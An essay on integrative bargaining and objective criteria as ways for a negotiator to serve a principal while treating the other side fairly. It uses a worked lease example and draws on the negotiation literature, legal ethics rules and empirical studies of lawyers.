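# Integrative bargaining and objective criteria as ways to serve a principal and treat the other side fairly

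## Where loyalty and fairness collide in a negotiation

In integrative bargaining, the parties look for terms that leave both of them better off instead of haggling over a fixed amount. Objective criteria are outside standards, such as a market price, a precedent or an expert's opinion, that the parties use to settle disagreements over terms. *Getting to Yes*, the 1981 handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury of the Harvard Negotiation Project, made both ideas widely known. Teachers of negotiation mostly present them as good technique. The two ideas are also an answer to an ethical difficulty for anyone who negotiates for somebody else, which is how to serve that person while treating the other side fairly.

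A lawyer settling a claim, a union official negotiating a contract and an agent letting a flat each act for a principal, the person or body they represent. They owe the principal loyalty, which means at least trying to get good terms. Most people would say they also have obligations to the counterpart, the party on the other side, probably including honesty and perhaps some concern for whether the deal is a decent one. These obligations conflict with loyalty if every dollar won for the principal comes from the counterpart. But a negotiator can meet both, at least up to a point, if some deals are better for both sides.

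### A lease with only the rent to settle

Suppose an agent is negotiating a 12-month lease for a landlord who would accept no less than $1,900 a month, with a tenant who would pay no more than $2,050. These figures are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Each party's reservation value is determined by its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. The landlord's might be the next applicant, and the tenant's might be another flat, with the cost and bother of finding it.

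The two reservation values are $150 a month apart, or $1,800 over the year. This is the surplus, the total by which a deal beats both parties' alternatives. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which language models negotiate business-school cases, defines each party's gain as the value it puts on the deal minus the value of its BATNA. The two gains add up to the surplus, and each party's share is its gain divided by the surplus. At a rent of $2,000, the landlord gains $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, and the tenant gains $50 a month, or $600 a year, so the landlord's share is two thirds.

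If the agent talks the rent up to $2,040, the landlord's gain rises to $1,680 and the tenant's falls to $120. This is value claiming, also called distributive bargaining, because the agent has raised one party's share of the surplus without changing its size. Every $10 change in the monthly rent moves $120 a year from one side to the other, and when rent is the only issue, bargaining can only transfer money between them.

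Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that no such change can improve. In the plain lease, every rent between $1,900 and $2,050 is on the frontier, including $1,975, which gives each side $900 for the year, and $2,049, which leaves the tenant $12. Efficiency in this sense rules out waste but doesn't determine who gets what, so an agent who wants to be both loyal and fair still has to decide how hard to push on the rent.

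### From integration to value creation

The standard proposal for escaping this position is integration, which Mary Parker Follett (1925) described in *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture to a conference on personnel administration. She named three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins outright. In compromise, both sides give something up. In integration, they find a solution in which both desires have a place and neither side sacrifices anything.

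Mary Parker Follett's example came from a small room in the Harvard Library. Another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This gave the other reader more air and kept the north wind off Follett, which was what each of them wanted. A half-open window would have given each of them only part of what they wanted.

Follett argued that people who settle for part of what they want will come back for the rest, so the conflict returns in another form. She also thought compromise teaches people to hide what they want. She described a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and their representatives asked for a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take the figure seriously, and the employers learned nothing from it about what the women thought they should have. Her first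 rule for integration was therefore to put your cards on the table. This is harder for a representative than for someone negotiating for themselves, because the information belongs to the principal.

She did not think integration was always possible. *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* (Cohen, 2020), a history of the concept, quotes her concession in the same lecture that two sons who both want the old family home usually cannot find an integration.

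Richard Walton and Robert McKersie brought the idea closer to economics in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), a study of bargaining between unions and employers. The field still uses their names for two of the processes they described. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the book, distributive bargaining covers situations where one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss, and integrative bargaining is the search for joint gain. According to Cohen, the underlying distinction is between two kinds of agenda item. An "issue" has a fixed total value for the parties to divide, while a "problem" can yield more or less total value depending on how they handle it. Wages were Walton and McKersie's typical example of a pure conflict of interest. Job security for workers and flexibility for managers might be a problem in their sense, because some arrangements serve both better than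 others do.

Fisher and Ury brought the distinction to a general readership in 1981. They retold the library story to support one of their four rules, which is to focus on interests (why a party wants something) rather than positions (what it demands). They also thanked Follett in the acknowledgements, though an admirer of hers admits in the Wolters Kluwer blog post *To Mary Parker Follett* to having missed her name there.

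The present vocabulary comes from David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). They replaced "integrative bargaining" with "creating value", partly because, as Sebenius later recalled in a passage that Cohen quotes, "integrative" sounded like calculus. Creating value means enlarging the surplus, and claiming value means taking a larger share of it. Lax and Sebenius also explained why negotiators often miss joint gains, although economists often assume that people will trade until none are left. Negotiators know too little about each other and have reasons to misrepresent what they want, so they often end up with less to divide than they could have had.

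Cohen argues that this was more than a change of label. Follett wanted workers and managers to change and integrate their desires by running an enterprise together, until dividing its product became a shared calculation and no separate contest over the shares remained. Lax and Sebenius took each person's preferences as given and looked for trades among them. In their view, a contest over shares follows every act of value creation.

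Cohen seems right about what Follett hoped for, but that depends on a lasting common undertaking, such as a factory, in which people's wants have time to change. A landlord and a tenant who may part after 12 months have little of that. The newer concept, which includes a contest over shares, is a better fit for them and for most people who hire a representative.

### Two trades added to the lease

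Suppose the landlord and the tenant also disagree about who looks after the small repairs and the garden, and whether the tenant may set up a workshop at home. If the tenant takes over the upkeep, the landlord saves $1,500 over the year, while the work costs the tenant, who is handy, only $300. If the landlord allows the workshop, the extra wear and worry cost the landlord $400, but the tenant, who would otherwise rent space elsewhere, gains $1,600.

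| | Landlord | Tenant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of $2,000, no trades | +$1,200 | +$600 | +$1,800 |
| Tenant takes over upkeep | +$1,500 | −$300 | +$1,200 |
| Landlord allows the workshop | −$400 | +$1,600 | +$1,200 |
| Rent of $2,000, both trades | +$2,300 | +$1,900 | +$4,200 |

With the rent unchanged, neither concession is a Pareto improvement alone, since the tenant would lose $300 by taking on the upkeep and the landlord would lose $400 by allowing the workshop. Together they leave the landlord $1,100 better off and the tenant $1,300 better off. Negotiation scholars use the term logrolling for exchanges like this, in which each side concedes on the issue it values less to gain on the one it values more. Zhu and colleagues measure efficiency as the surplus a deal achieves divided by the largest surplus possible. By that measure, the plain lease was only 43 percent efficient.

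If the workshop were out of the question, the landlord could still pay the tenant for the upkeep by taking between $25 and $125 a month off the rent, and both would be better off. This supports a criticism that Sebenius later made of the standard vocabulary. According to *Problems with Teaching “Integrative” Negotiation*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, he objected that people confuse issues with behavior. The terms "distributive" and "integrative" describe what negotiators do with money, not money itself.

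The trades also change the rent at which each side would walk away. The landlord now gets a net $1,100 a year from the other terms and so could accept about $92 a month less than before, or roughly $1,808. The tenant gets a net $1,300 a year and could pay about $108 a month more, or roughly $2,158. Both parties would be better off with any rent between those figures than with no deal. If a dollar of rent counts the same for both sides and no further trade is available, every rent in that range is also efficient, because changing it helps one party exactly as much as it hurts the other.

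The law professor Russell Korobkin claims that integrative bargaining affects a negotiation only when it moves one or both parties' walk-away points and so creates new value, according to *Against Integrative Bargaining*, Indisputably's report of a talk he gave. The two lease trades meet this test because they move both parties' walk-away points.

Korobkin also held that truly integrative deals are rare, which would make the lease an unusually favorable example. Young (2012), in *How to Win a Pie-Eating Contest*, a short piece that refers law students to Korobkin's work, gives one reason. If most car buyers value floor mats at more than the mats cost the dealer, dealers will already sell cars with mats in them, and nobody has to discover the trade while negotiating. Leases probably work in a similar way, with any swap that suited nearly every landlord and tenant already in the standard form.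 The remaining trades are likely to depend on the particular people involved, like this tenant's skill with repairs and need for a workshop, and a negotiator will not always find one.

### A larger amount to divide

Two of the three disputes are now settled. A loyal agent on either side has no reason to reopen them, because undoing either trade would shrink the surplus by $1,200, and the side that gained from undoing it could have got at least as much through the rent. By proposing the trades, the agent both served the landlord and treated the tenant well.

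The rent is still unsettled, and more money is now at stake. The range of acceptable rents has grown from $150 a month to $350, and the amount to divide from $1,800 to $4,200. Korobkin made the point about Follett's own example in a passage that Cohen quotes. The two readers in the library opened a window next door and did not bargain over the gain, but they could have. One of them could have paid the other for agreeing to it and still come out ahead. Likewise, the landlord and the tenant could leave the rent at $2,000 and each keep whatever the trades bring them, but neither is bound to that figure. Young concludes that integrative potential can make distributive skill more important, because the parties still have to divide the larger surplus.

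How well the tenant does now depends on the rent the agent gets. At $2,100, which is more than the tenant would have paid for the plain lease, the tenant gains $700 and the landlord $3,500. The tenant is slightly better off than under the plain lease at $2,000, so the trades give some protection against a hard bargainer, up to a rent of about $2,108. At $2,150 the landlord gains $4,100 and the tenant $100, which is less than the $600 the tenant would have gained under the plain lease at $2,000. The agreement is still efficient, and the tenant would still sign it if the only other choice were to walk away.

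The size of the surplus also depends on how the parties value things, which can matter for fairness before anyone discusses the rent. The upkeep costs the tenant $300 because the tenant would do it for roughly that much, and a tenant who is short of money may put a low price on free weekends. Cohen notes that when valuations follow from people's material positions, expanding the surplus can mean profiting from differences of class. The tenant in the example would still be worse off without the trade, but a large surplus is weak evidence that a deal is fair if part of it exists because one side is poor.

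How much of the conflict between loyalty and fairness has gone depends partly on what loyalty requires. If the agent only has to leave the landlord better off than under the plain lease at $2,000, any rent above about $1,908 will do. Every rent between about $1,908 and $2,108 is a Pareto improvement on that lease, so the agent has $200 a month of room to be fair to the tenant without failing the landlord. If loyalty means getting the landlord the best terms the tenant would accept, the target is now about $2,158. Stopping at $2,000 would give up $1,900 a year of the landlord's possible gain, compared with $600 under the plain lease.

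## Adversarial and problem-solving lawyers as models for a representative

Lawyers have argued in detail over how much loyalty requires of a representative, and they can lose their licenses for breaking written rules of conduct. Two models dominate the argument. In the adversarial model, a lawyer tries to get the client as large a share as the law allows. In the problem-solving model, a lawyer looks for terms that meet both parties' needs.

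### Two ways to prepare for the lease

An adversarial lawyer for the landlord would start with the rent, working out the least the landlord would take, the most the tenant might pay, and an opening demand that leaves room to come down. The lawyer might ask for $2,200, concede in small steps, and reveal nothing about the landlord's costs, including the $1,500 a year for upkeep. Success would be a rent close to $2,050, the most the tenant would pay.

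The law professor Carrie Menkel-Meadow's *Toward Another View of Legal Negotiation* (1984) described this kind of bargaining as a series of concessions that ends in compromise. She thought lawyers bargain this way because they assume that both sides value the same limited things equally, and because they have a court in mind, where one party wins and the other loses. Neither assumption fits the lease, because the upkeep is worth five times as much to the landlord as it costs the tenant, and no court would order a landlord to allow a workshop in return for some gardening.

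A problem-solving lawyer would prepare by asking different questions, such as which parts of running the flat are a nuisance to the landlord and why the landlord dislikes the idea of a workshop. In the negotiation, the lawyer would ask the tenant similar questions and disclose enough about the upkeep for the tenant to offer to take it on. Craver (2011) adds in *The Impact of Negotiator Styles on Bargaining Interactions* that problem solvers open with realistic demands, rely on objective standards and rarely threaten, while adversarial lawyers do the opposite.

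A problem solver's measure of success is harder to define. In *Bargaining in the Dark*, Condlin (1992) summarizes the view as holding that each participant cares more about the best outcome for everyone concerned than about the best outcome for their own side. Condlin is a critic, and Menkel-Meadow's own claim was more modest. According to *Counseling about More Than the Law*, a commentary on her article, she ended by recommending problem solving because it "returns the solution of the problem to the client". On that account, the lawyer still works for the client but asks what the client wants instead of assuming that it is money.

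Both models combine a method with an aim, but a lawyer could use the open method and still want the largest possible share for the client. This possibility makes much of the evidence on how lawyers behave hard to interpret.

### What the rules require and what they leave open

The client decides whether to accept a deal. Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which state bars generally base their own rules, requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision whether to settle. A lawyer who thinks $2,000 is a fair rent cannot accept or reject it against the landlord's wishes. The lawyer can still argue with the landlord. Rule 2.1 allows lawyers to advise clients on nonlegal consequences, so the lawyer may point out that a tenant who feels cheated will probably move out after a year.

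Duties toward the other side are narrower and mostly concern lying. Korobkin, Moffitt and Welsh (2004), in *The Law of Bargaining*, explain that under American common law a negotiator is liable for a false statement only if it was material and the other party reasonably relied on it. A car seller who falsely promises eighty miles to the gallon can be liable, but one who promises "good" mileage probably isn't, because no reasonable buyer would rely on sales talk. Courts treat a half-truth, or any step taken to hide a fact, as a lie. Negotiators probably still have no general duty to volunteer bad news, but some courts require sellers to disclose known defects that a buyer couldn't easily find, such as an insect infestation in a house.

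Lawyers must also obey Rule 4.1, which forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. The rule covers roughly the same statements as the common law, but a bar association can discipline a lawyer for a lie that harmed nobody. A letting agent who isn't a lawyer is bound only by the common law and any rules of the local letting trade.

Neither the common law nor Rule 4.1 stops a negotiator from lying about a reservation value. Korobkin and colleagues call this universally recognized, reasoning that such lies are common and no reasonable negotiator would believe them. They cite an insurance adjuster who told a claimant that $900 was all he could pay, and who would not have been liable for fraud even if that was false. Lying about a rival offer is riskier. In a 1952 Massachusetts case over rent, the court held that falsely claiming a named third party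 had offered $10,000 a year could be grounds for a suit, since the listener had no easy way to check. So the landlord's agent may say that the landlord won't go below $2,100 even if that is false, but risks a suit by falsely saying that another applicant has offered $2,100.

The freedom to bluff extends to the trades. The agent could probably claim that the landlord would want $1,500 a year to put up with the workshop, when $400 would be enough. If the agent asked for $1,700, the tenant, who gains only $1,600 from the workshop, would drop the idea, and the two sides would lose $1,200 a year in joint gain. The law therefore protects the tenant against lies about the flat and rival applicants, but not against lies about how much each side values a term. Negotiators need the truth about those values to find joint gains.

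The law usually doesn't require a fair price either. A landlord may threaten to let the flat to someone else, and a court will step in for duress only if the threat was improper and the tenant had no reasonable alternative. In an ordinary lease, a lawyer who obeys every rule can therefore still take nearly the whole surplus for the client. Judges do review the terms in a few settings. Most states require a court to ratify a divorce agreement, and a judge must find a class-action settlement fair because class members can do little to monitor their own lawyers.

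### How lawyers rate one another

Much of the debate over which model works better rests on two surveys that asked lawyers about their opponents. Gerald Williams of Brigham Young University ran the first in 1976. *How Lawyers Negotiate*, Hutcheson's doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, reports that Williams and his colleagues mailed a questionnaire to about 2,000 lawyers in Denver and Phoenix, asking each to describe the opposing lawyer in their most recent negotiation. They also interviewed 45 of the respondents and videotaped 14 lawyers in simulated negotiations. In 1999, Andrea Kupfer Schneider surveyed lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee with an updated version of the questionnaire and published the results in *Shattering Negotiation Myths* (Schneider 2002). Craver reports the figures from both surveys.

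| | Williams, 1976 | Schneider, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative or problem-solving lawyers** | 65% of those described | 64% of those described |
| Rated effective | 59% | 54% |
| Rated average | 38% | 42% |
| Rated ineffective | 3% | 4% |
| **Competitive or adversarial lawyers** | 24% of those described | 36% of those described |
| Rated effective | 25% | 9% |
| Rated average | 42% | 37% |
| Rated ineffective | 33% | 53% |

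Schneider concluded that the results should end the myth that adversarial bargaining is more effective and less risky. The share of adversarial lawyers rated effective fell from 25 to 9 percent between the surveys, but this is weaker evidence of change than it looks because, as Craver notes, Schneider's study described adversarial lawyers with more negative adjectives than Williams's did. Still, in both surveys cooperative lawyers were more than twice as likely as competitive ones to be rated effective.

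It is much less clear what the respondents meant by "effective". Williams never defined the word, and Hutcheson reports that Condlin considers this a fatal defect, since nobody can know what question the respondents thought they were answering. Condlin also objects that the same people both classified and graded their opponents' behavior, and that the survey didn't separate what the opponents said from how they said it. Hutcheson's own interviews with practicing lawyers suggest that they judge effectiveness subjectively, mainly by their impression of whether the client was satisfied.

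Asking opponents to rate lawyers has a further problem. Suppose the landlord's agent settles for $1,950 with both trades, and the tenant's lawyer later fills in the questionnaire. The tenant's lawyer knows the agent could have gotten about $2,158 from the tenant, and has good reason to think well of an agent who didn't find that out. The ratings are decent evidence of whom lawyers respect and like to deal with, but they don't measure what the clients got.

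They also don't show that most lawyers solve problems in Menkel-Meadow's sense. Heumann and Hyman (1997), in *Negotiation Methods and Litigation Settlement Methods in New Jersey*, gave 515 litigators definitions of two methods and asked how often they used each. On average, the litigators reported using positional bargaining, an exchange of demands and concessions, in 71 percent of cases and problem solving in 16 percent, yet 61 percent of them wanted more problem solving. Only about a fifth of the lawyers sent the questionnaire returned it, but Heumann and Hyman's interviews and observations of 71 settlement conferences supported these findings. Heumann and Hyman attributed the gap between what lawyers wanted and what they did to habit, a limited vocabulary for negotiation, and the time and expense of changing established practice. If two thirds of lawyers seem cooperative to their opponents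 while most cases settle by haggling, then "cooperative" probably mostly describes courteous haggling.

Both surveys also found that effective lawyers of either style wanted to maximize their own client's return, which fits this reading. Craver therefore calls many of the admired cooperative lawyers "wolves in sheepskin". He recommends combining the two styles in what he calls competitive problem solving, where the lawyer is pleasant, looks for joint gains, and then claims most of them.

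There is less evidence on actual results, and it is mixed. From thirty-five years of teaching legal negotiation, Craver reports that the winner of a one-sided deal is almost always the competitive negotiator, but that competitive negotiators also fail to reach a deal more often and cooperative ones usually achieve more in total. This is one teacher's experience, mostly with students. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Harvard researchers compared friendly and firm requests for a discount in a field experiment and a laboratory experiment, and the friendly buyers paid 15 percent more. Those buyers were haggling over a price with strangers, however, and had no upkeep or workshop to trade. The finding is a warning to a warm representative negotiating a lease in which only the rent is open, but it is much weaker evidence about a negotiation with several issues.

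### Hiring someone the other side can trust

Two clients might both prefer open lawyers and still end up with guarded ones. Suppose two open lawyers would find the two trades and settle at $2,000, while two guarded lawyers would miss them and sign the plain lease at the same rent. If only one lawyer is open, the guarded one uses the information the open one shares to find the trades, then moves the rent to $2,150 if representing the landlord or $1,850 if representing the tenant. Each cell below gives the landlord's gain and then the tenant's.

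| | Tenant's lawyer open | Tenant's lawyer guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Landlord's lawyer open** | $2,300, $1,900 | $500, $3,700 |
| **Landlord's lawyer guarded** | $4,100, $100 | $1,200, $600 |

The landlord does better with a guarded lawyer whatever the tenant's lawyer does, and the same is true for the tenant. If both choose guarded lawyers, they share $1,800 instead of the $4,200 they could have shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The parties could promise each other to be open, but neither would have much reason to believe the other.

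Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), argued that lawyers can supply the missing commitment. The landlord and tenant may meet only once, but a lawyer negotiates for years and can build a reputation for cooperating. If each client can see whom the other has hired before anyone discloses anything, each can choose a lawyer known to cooperate on condition that the other does too. The landlord then gets $2,300 if both lawyers are open or $1,200 if both are guarded. A landlord who later wanted to exploit the tenant would have to replace the lawyer, which would warn the tenant, or persuade the lawyer to go along. Persuasion would be difficult because the landlord would get the extra $1,800 while the lawyer's reputation would suffer.

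This makes cooperation a service to the client, and so a form of loyalty. It works only if lawyers have accurate reputations that other lawyers know, and if no client matters more to a lawyer than that reputation. Switching lawyers also does little to protect a tenant who has already revealed how much the workshop is worth.

The available evidence suggests that these conditions often fail. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) studied disputes that went to arbitration, some of them over many years in New Jersey. Each party had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, but doing so left the parties jointly worse off. Early on, expert agents may have moderated their clients' biases. Over time nearly everyone hired a lawyer, although agreeing to go without would have been cheaper and apparently wouldn't have changed the results. The study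 examined whether parties hired lawyers at all, so it doesn't directly test whether they would choose cooperative ones, but it found that the dilemma persisted through years of repeated dealing.

In *What Family Lawyers are Really Doing When They Negotiate*, Schneider (2006) found that family lawyers appear to be more adversarial than other lawyers, even though reputations ought to work well in family law because divorcing parents often have to keep dealing with each other.

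Family lawyers also made the best-known attempt to write the commitment into a contract. In collaborative law, which dates from the early 1990s, both clients and both lawyers promise to be open and not to bluff. If they fail to settle, both lawyers must withdraw, and the clients must hire new ones to go to court. Carrying out a threat to litigate is therefore expensive for the clients and for their lawyers, who would lose the work.

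The withdrawal clause can also harm the client it is meant to help. A lawyer who must withdraw if talks fail has a reason to recommend a poor settlement, and a client who would then have to pay a second lawyer has a reason to accept it. Some lawyers therefore practice cooperative law, which keeps the promises of openness but has no duty to withdraw. This removes the conflict of interest but makes the promises much less credible.

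### Whose money pays for cooperation

Condlin's 1992 article bases its case against the cooperative lawyer on a conflict between two sets of norms. Under practical norms, lawyers should maximize long-run returns by maintaining good bargaining relationships and satisfying the parties' interests in the aggregate. Under ethical norms, they should get the most they can for the present client, if the client so instructs, regardless of the effect on future bargaining. Condlin thinks lawyers often can't follow both, and he explains much of the bluster and evasion in legal bargaining as an adaptation to this conflict. He wrote about settling disputes but expected the analysis to apply to deals such as leases.

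The objection applies to Gilson and Mnookin's argument. A lawyer who protects a reputation by not exploiting the tenant is making this landlord pay for something that will benefit the lawyer and later clients. Stopping at $2,000 can cost the landlord up to $1,900 a year. The landlord has agreed to this only if they chose the lawyer for that reputation, in which case they also share in its benefits.

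Condlin's later paper *Bargaining with a Hugger* (2007) argues that the theory of cooperative bargaining assumes people at their best, who share information candidly and settle their differences by agreed standards, and that real disputes are seldom like that. In his view, lawyers do best for clients when they are secretive as well as open, and suspicious as well as trusting, which is close to Craver's hybrid. *Every Day and in Every Way, We Are Becoming Meta and Meta* (Condlin, 2008) suggests that much cooperative theory may be familiar adversarial technique under friendlier names.

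Defenders of problem solving reply that adversarial habits also lose clients money. Harvard Law School's *Bargain Hunting*, an article on Mnookin's later book *Beyond Winning*, reports his view that threats, insults and bluffs get in the way of productive negotiation, and quotes a lawyer who thinks full representation includes exploring every possibility. In the lease example, an open lawyer who found both trades and settled at a rent of $2,000 would gain the landlord $2,300. A guarded lawyer who missed the trades would gain the landlord only $1,800, even with the highest rent the tenant would pay, $2,050.

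Hard bargaining may serve the landlord once the trades have come to light. At $2,150 the landlord gains $4,100, but the tenant gains only $100 and may walk away in annoyance, leaving the landlord with only the next-best alternative. Insisting on $2,150 is better on average than a certain gain of $2,300 at $2,000 only if the tenant would accept more than 56 percent of the time. A lawyer might reasonably judge the odds to be better than that, or try $2,080 first. The drawbacks of adversarial habits are therefore a good reason to look for trades and avoid insults, but a much weaker reason to leave the tenant a decent share.

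How hard a lawyer should bargain also depends on what the client wants. *The Lawyer's Dilemma* (Hurder, 2007) finds much in common between problem solving and client-centered lawyering, in which the client's own goals direct the work. Condlin's duty to maximize likewise applies to clients who want their lawyer to maximize. Plenty of landlords would accept less rent from a tenant who stays and looks after the garden, and some would do so because they think it right. A lawyer who asks the client, and then stops at $2,000 on the client's instructions, has permission to give up the rest.

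A lawyer who assumes the client is greedy or generous without asking takes over a decision that belongs to the client. If the landlord hears the advice and still wants $2,150, the lawyer can refuse to lie about rival applicants and may be able to withdraw, but otherwise has to ask for $2,150.

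## Finding joint gains by trading across issues

Whether an agent wants the highest rent the tenant will bear or wants to treat the tenant well, the agent first has to find the upkeep and workshop trades. No one tells the agent what each term is worth to each side. The landlord may never have considered that a tenant could do the upkeep, and the tenant may not mention the workshop after seeing "residential use only" in the listing. Negotiation teachers largely agree on how to look for trades like these.

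### The procedure on the lease

Like a problem-solving lawyer, the agent starts by asking the landlord the reason for each demand. The landlord may object to a workshop for fear of scratched floors, and may want a tenant who is "no trouble" because calling out a handyman every few weeks is expensive. The agent can usually meet the interest behind a demand in several ways, not only the one the landlord demanded.

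Next the agent asks the landlord what each term is worth over the year, to compare whole packages. A rent of $1,950 with both trades gains the landlord $1,700, while a plain lease at $2,040 gains $1,680. An agent who looked only at the rent would choose the plain lease, which is worth less to the landlord.

The agent then has to learn the tenant's priorities. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003), an article for managers, recommends telling the other side what matters most to you and asking the same of them. The agent could say that the landlord is tired of arranging repairs, and ask which terms the tenant would least like to give up. A ranking is enough to start with, and neither side has to disclose a reservation value, though revealing a ranking can still be risky.

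Some issues, called compatible issues, need no trade because both parties want the same outcome, often without knowing it. For example, a tenant may want a lease to start on the first of the month because the old lease ends then, and the landlord may want the same date because an empty flat earns no rent. If each assumes the other wants the fifteenth, they may compromise on the eighth, which suits neither.

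The remaining issues, the upkeep and the workshop, could be settled by logrolling. Many negotiators would instead meet halfway on everything. The tenant would do the garden but not the repairs, and use the workshop every other week. If half of each concession has half the value of the whole, the results at a rent of $2,000 are as follows.

| Rent of $2,000 | Landlord | Tenant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
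| No trades | $1,200 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Halfway on each issue | $1,750 | $1,250 | $3,000 |
| Both trades in full | $2,300 | $1,900 | $4,200 |

Meeting halfway is better than not trading, but it wastes $1,200, half of what the two trades could add. The halfway deal may be worse than it looks in the table, because a tenant who can use the workshop only every other week might still have to rent space elsewhere, and would then be worse off than under the plain lease.

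### Several offers at once

The agent may not get straight answers about the tenant's priorities, but can learn a lot from how the tenant reacts to offers. Bazerman advises making three very different offers at the same time, all equally profitable to your own side. Suppose the agent is aiming for a gain of $2,300 for the landlord. The agent can use the scores to work out the rent that would produce this gain with each set of terms. The gains below are rounded to the nearest $100.

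| Offer | Monthly rent | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lease | $2,092 | $2,300 | −$500 |
| Tenant does the upkeep | $1,967 | $2,300 | $700 |
| Tenant does the upkeep and has the workshop | $2,000 | $2,300 | $1,900 |

The tenant will prefer the third offer. Because the landlord does equally well from all three, the offer the tenant likes best also has the largest surplus. The agent finds the efficient package without the tenant saying what the workshop is worth. However, a careful tenant can infer from the offers that the landlord would give up $125 a month to be rid of the upkeep.

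If the tenant turns down all three, the agent can change the terms again before lowering the landlord's target. Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis called this heuristic trial and error. In their experiments, published in 1975, negotiators tried a variety of packages at one level of profit before moving to a lower one. The method can work without much understanding of the other side. If the agent held out for a gain of $3,500, only the package with both trades, at a rent of $2,100, would leave the tenant better off than walking away. An agent who kept trying packages would eventually find it.

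A deal is on the Pareto frontier when no change to a term, even with a compensating change in the rent, would benefit both sides. The lease reaches that point once both trades are made and only the rent is left to settle.

Experimental evidence supports making offers on several issues together. In *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) combined 42 samples totaling 1,728 negotiating pairs. The more often a pair made offers covering several issues, the higher its joint gains tended to be (a correlation of 0.31). Single-issue offers were associated with lower joint gains (−0.23). The correlation for multi-issue offers stayed at 0.31 after the researchers controlled for information sharing and competitive behavior, but it was close to zero among MBA students.

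A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in joint gains, and part of it may arise because negotiators who have already spotted a trade tend to propose packages. But in experiments that Yao and colleagues cite, pairs told to make only package offers did better than pairs told to settle one issue at a time. The case for offering several packages at once is weaker. Yao and colleagues describe experiments by Leonardelli and colleagues in which simultaneous offers had mixed effects on joint gains.

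### Where joint gains come from

In the lease, the workshop trade depends on the parties having different priorities, and the upkeep trade depends on them having different abilities, because the tenant is handy. Lax and Sebenius, who made "creating value" the standard term, also described gains from shared interests and from differences in forecasts, timing and attitudes to risk.

Parties who disagree about the future can bet on it. Suppose the seller of a shop thinks there is an 80 percent chance that next year's sales will pass a certain level, while the buyer thinks the chance is 20 percent. The buyer could promise to pay $10,000 if sales pass that level, in return for $5,000 off the price today. The seller values the promise at $8,000 and the buyer expects it to cost $2,000, so each expects to come out $3,000 ahead.

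Two sides can also gain from having different attitudes to risk. A tenant on a tight budget might pay $30 a month more for a promise that the rent won't rise at renewal, while a landlord with twenty flats, who can absorb a bad year, might ask only $10 for it.

In a well-known example of a gain from timing, farmers and an oil company in Iraq nearly came to blows over land after the fall of Saddam Hussein. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) retells the case from a later edition of *Getting to Yes*. The farmers had already planted crops and needed the land at once, while the company would need it only after it had finished exploring. When a government official stepped in and found this out, the two sides could agree to let the farmers stay for the time being.

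Shared interests include compatible issues, such as the start date of the lease. In Bazerman's example, a company wants its employees to have more training so that it can move them between jobs, and the employees want the same training for job security.

### Why people miss them

Negotiators often fail to find gains like these even when researchers have made sure that they exist. In one of Pruitt and Lewis's experiments, as Chang and colleagues recount it, each negotiator had to earn 2,300. The obvious compromise was worth only 4,000 to the two of them together, so a pair could succeed only by finding a better arrangement. More than 40 percent of the 25 pairs failed. Pairs whom Pruitt and Lewis had classed as complex thinkers succeeded more often than the others, 67 percent against 46 percent, but that gap amounts to two or three pairs and could easily be chance (Chang and colleagues calculate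 a p-value of 0.16).

Leigh Thompson, a psychologist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and her colleagues did much of the later work on why negotiators miss joint gains. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people start a negotiation believing that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. They identified two errors. In the fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that one side's gain on any issue is an equal loss to the other. A landlord making this error would assume that the tenant dislikes doing the upkeep as much as the landlord does. In the incompatibility error, a negotiator fails to see that both sides want the same thing. The two errors turned out to be unrelated, so an agent who has learned to look for trades may still haggle over the start date when both sides want the same one.

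People did correct these beliefs, mostly in the first few minutes, and those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. In further experiments reported in *Judgment tasks and biases* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), an initial mistaken belief didn't necessarily hurt negotiators who disproved it early. Better negotiators may simply learn faster, so this doesn't prove that early questions raise earnings. Still, asking about priorities in the first five minutes takes little effort.

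Thompson ran a negotiation simulation in which both parties wanted exactly the same outcome on two of the eight issues. According to Bazerman, 39 percent of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Many of those who did agree thought they had beaten the other side. An agent who wrongly believed this would report a false win to the landlord, and might use the same tactics again where they do harm.

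Negotiators with better information can still miss joint gains. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviews 32 experiments in which people settled on terms that both sides liked less than another available deal, sometimes even when they knew that their interests agreed. Suspicion may be part of the explanation. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. Of those told that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 percent thought it strongly favored the Soviet Union, while 27 percent of those who believed it was President Reagan's thought it favored the Soviet Union. A tenant may likewise suspect a workshop clause because the landlord's agent proposed it, which is one reason to offer a choice of packages.

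Thompson's article *They saw a negotiation* reports that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. Greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral ones more accurate. In *Team negotiation*, Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team, and that teams found more trades than people negotiating alone. A landlord who works through the lease with an agent might get some of the same benefit, although the experiments didn't test that.

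### When concern for the other side helps

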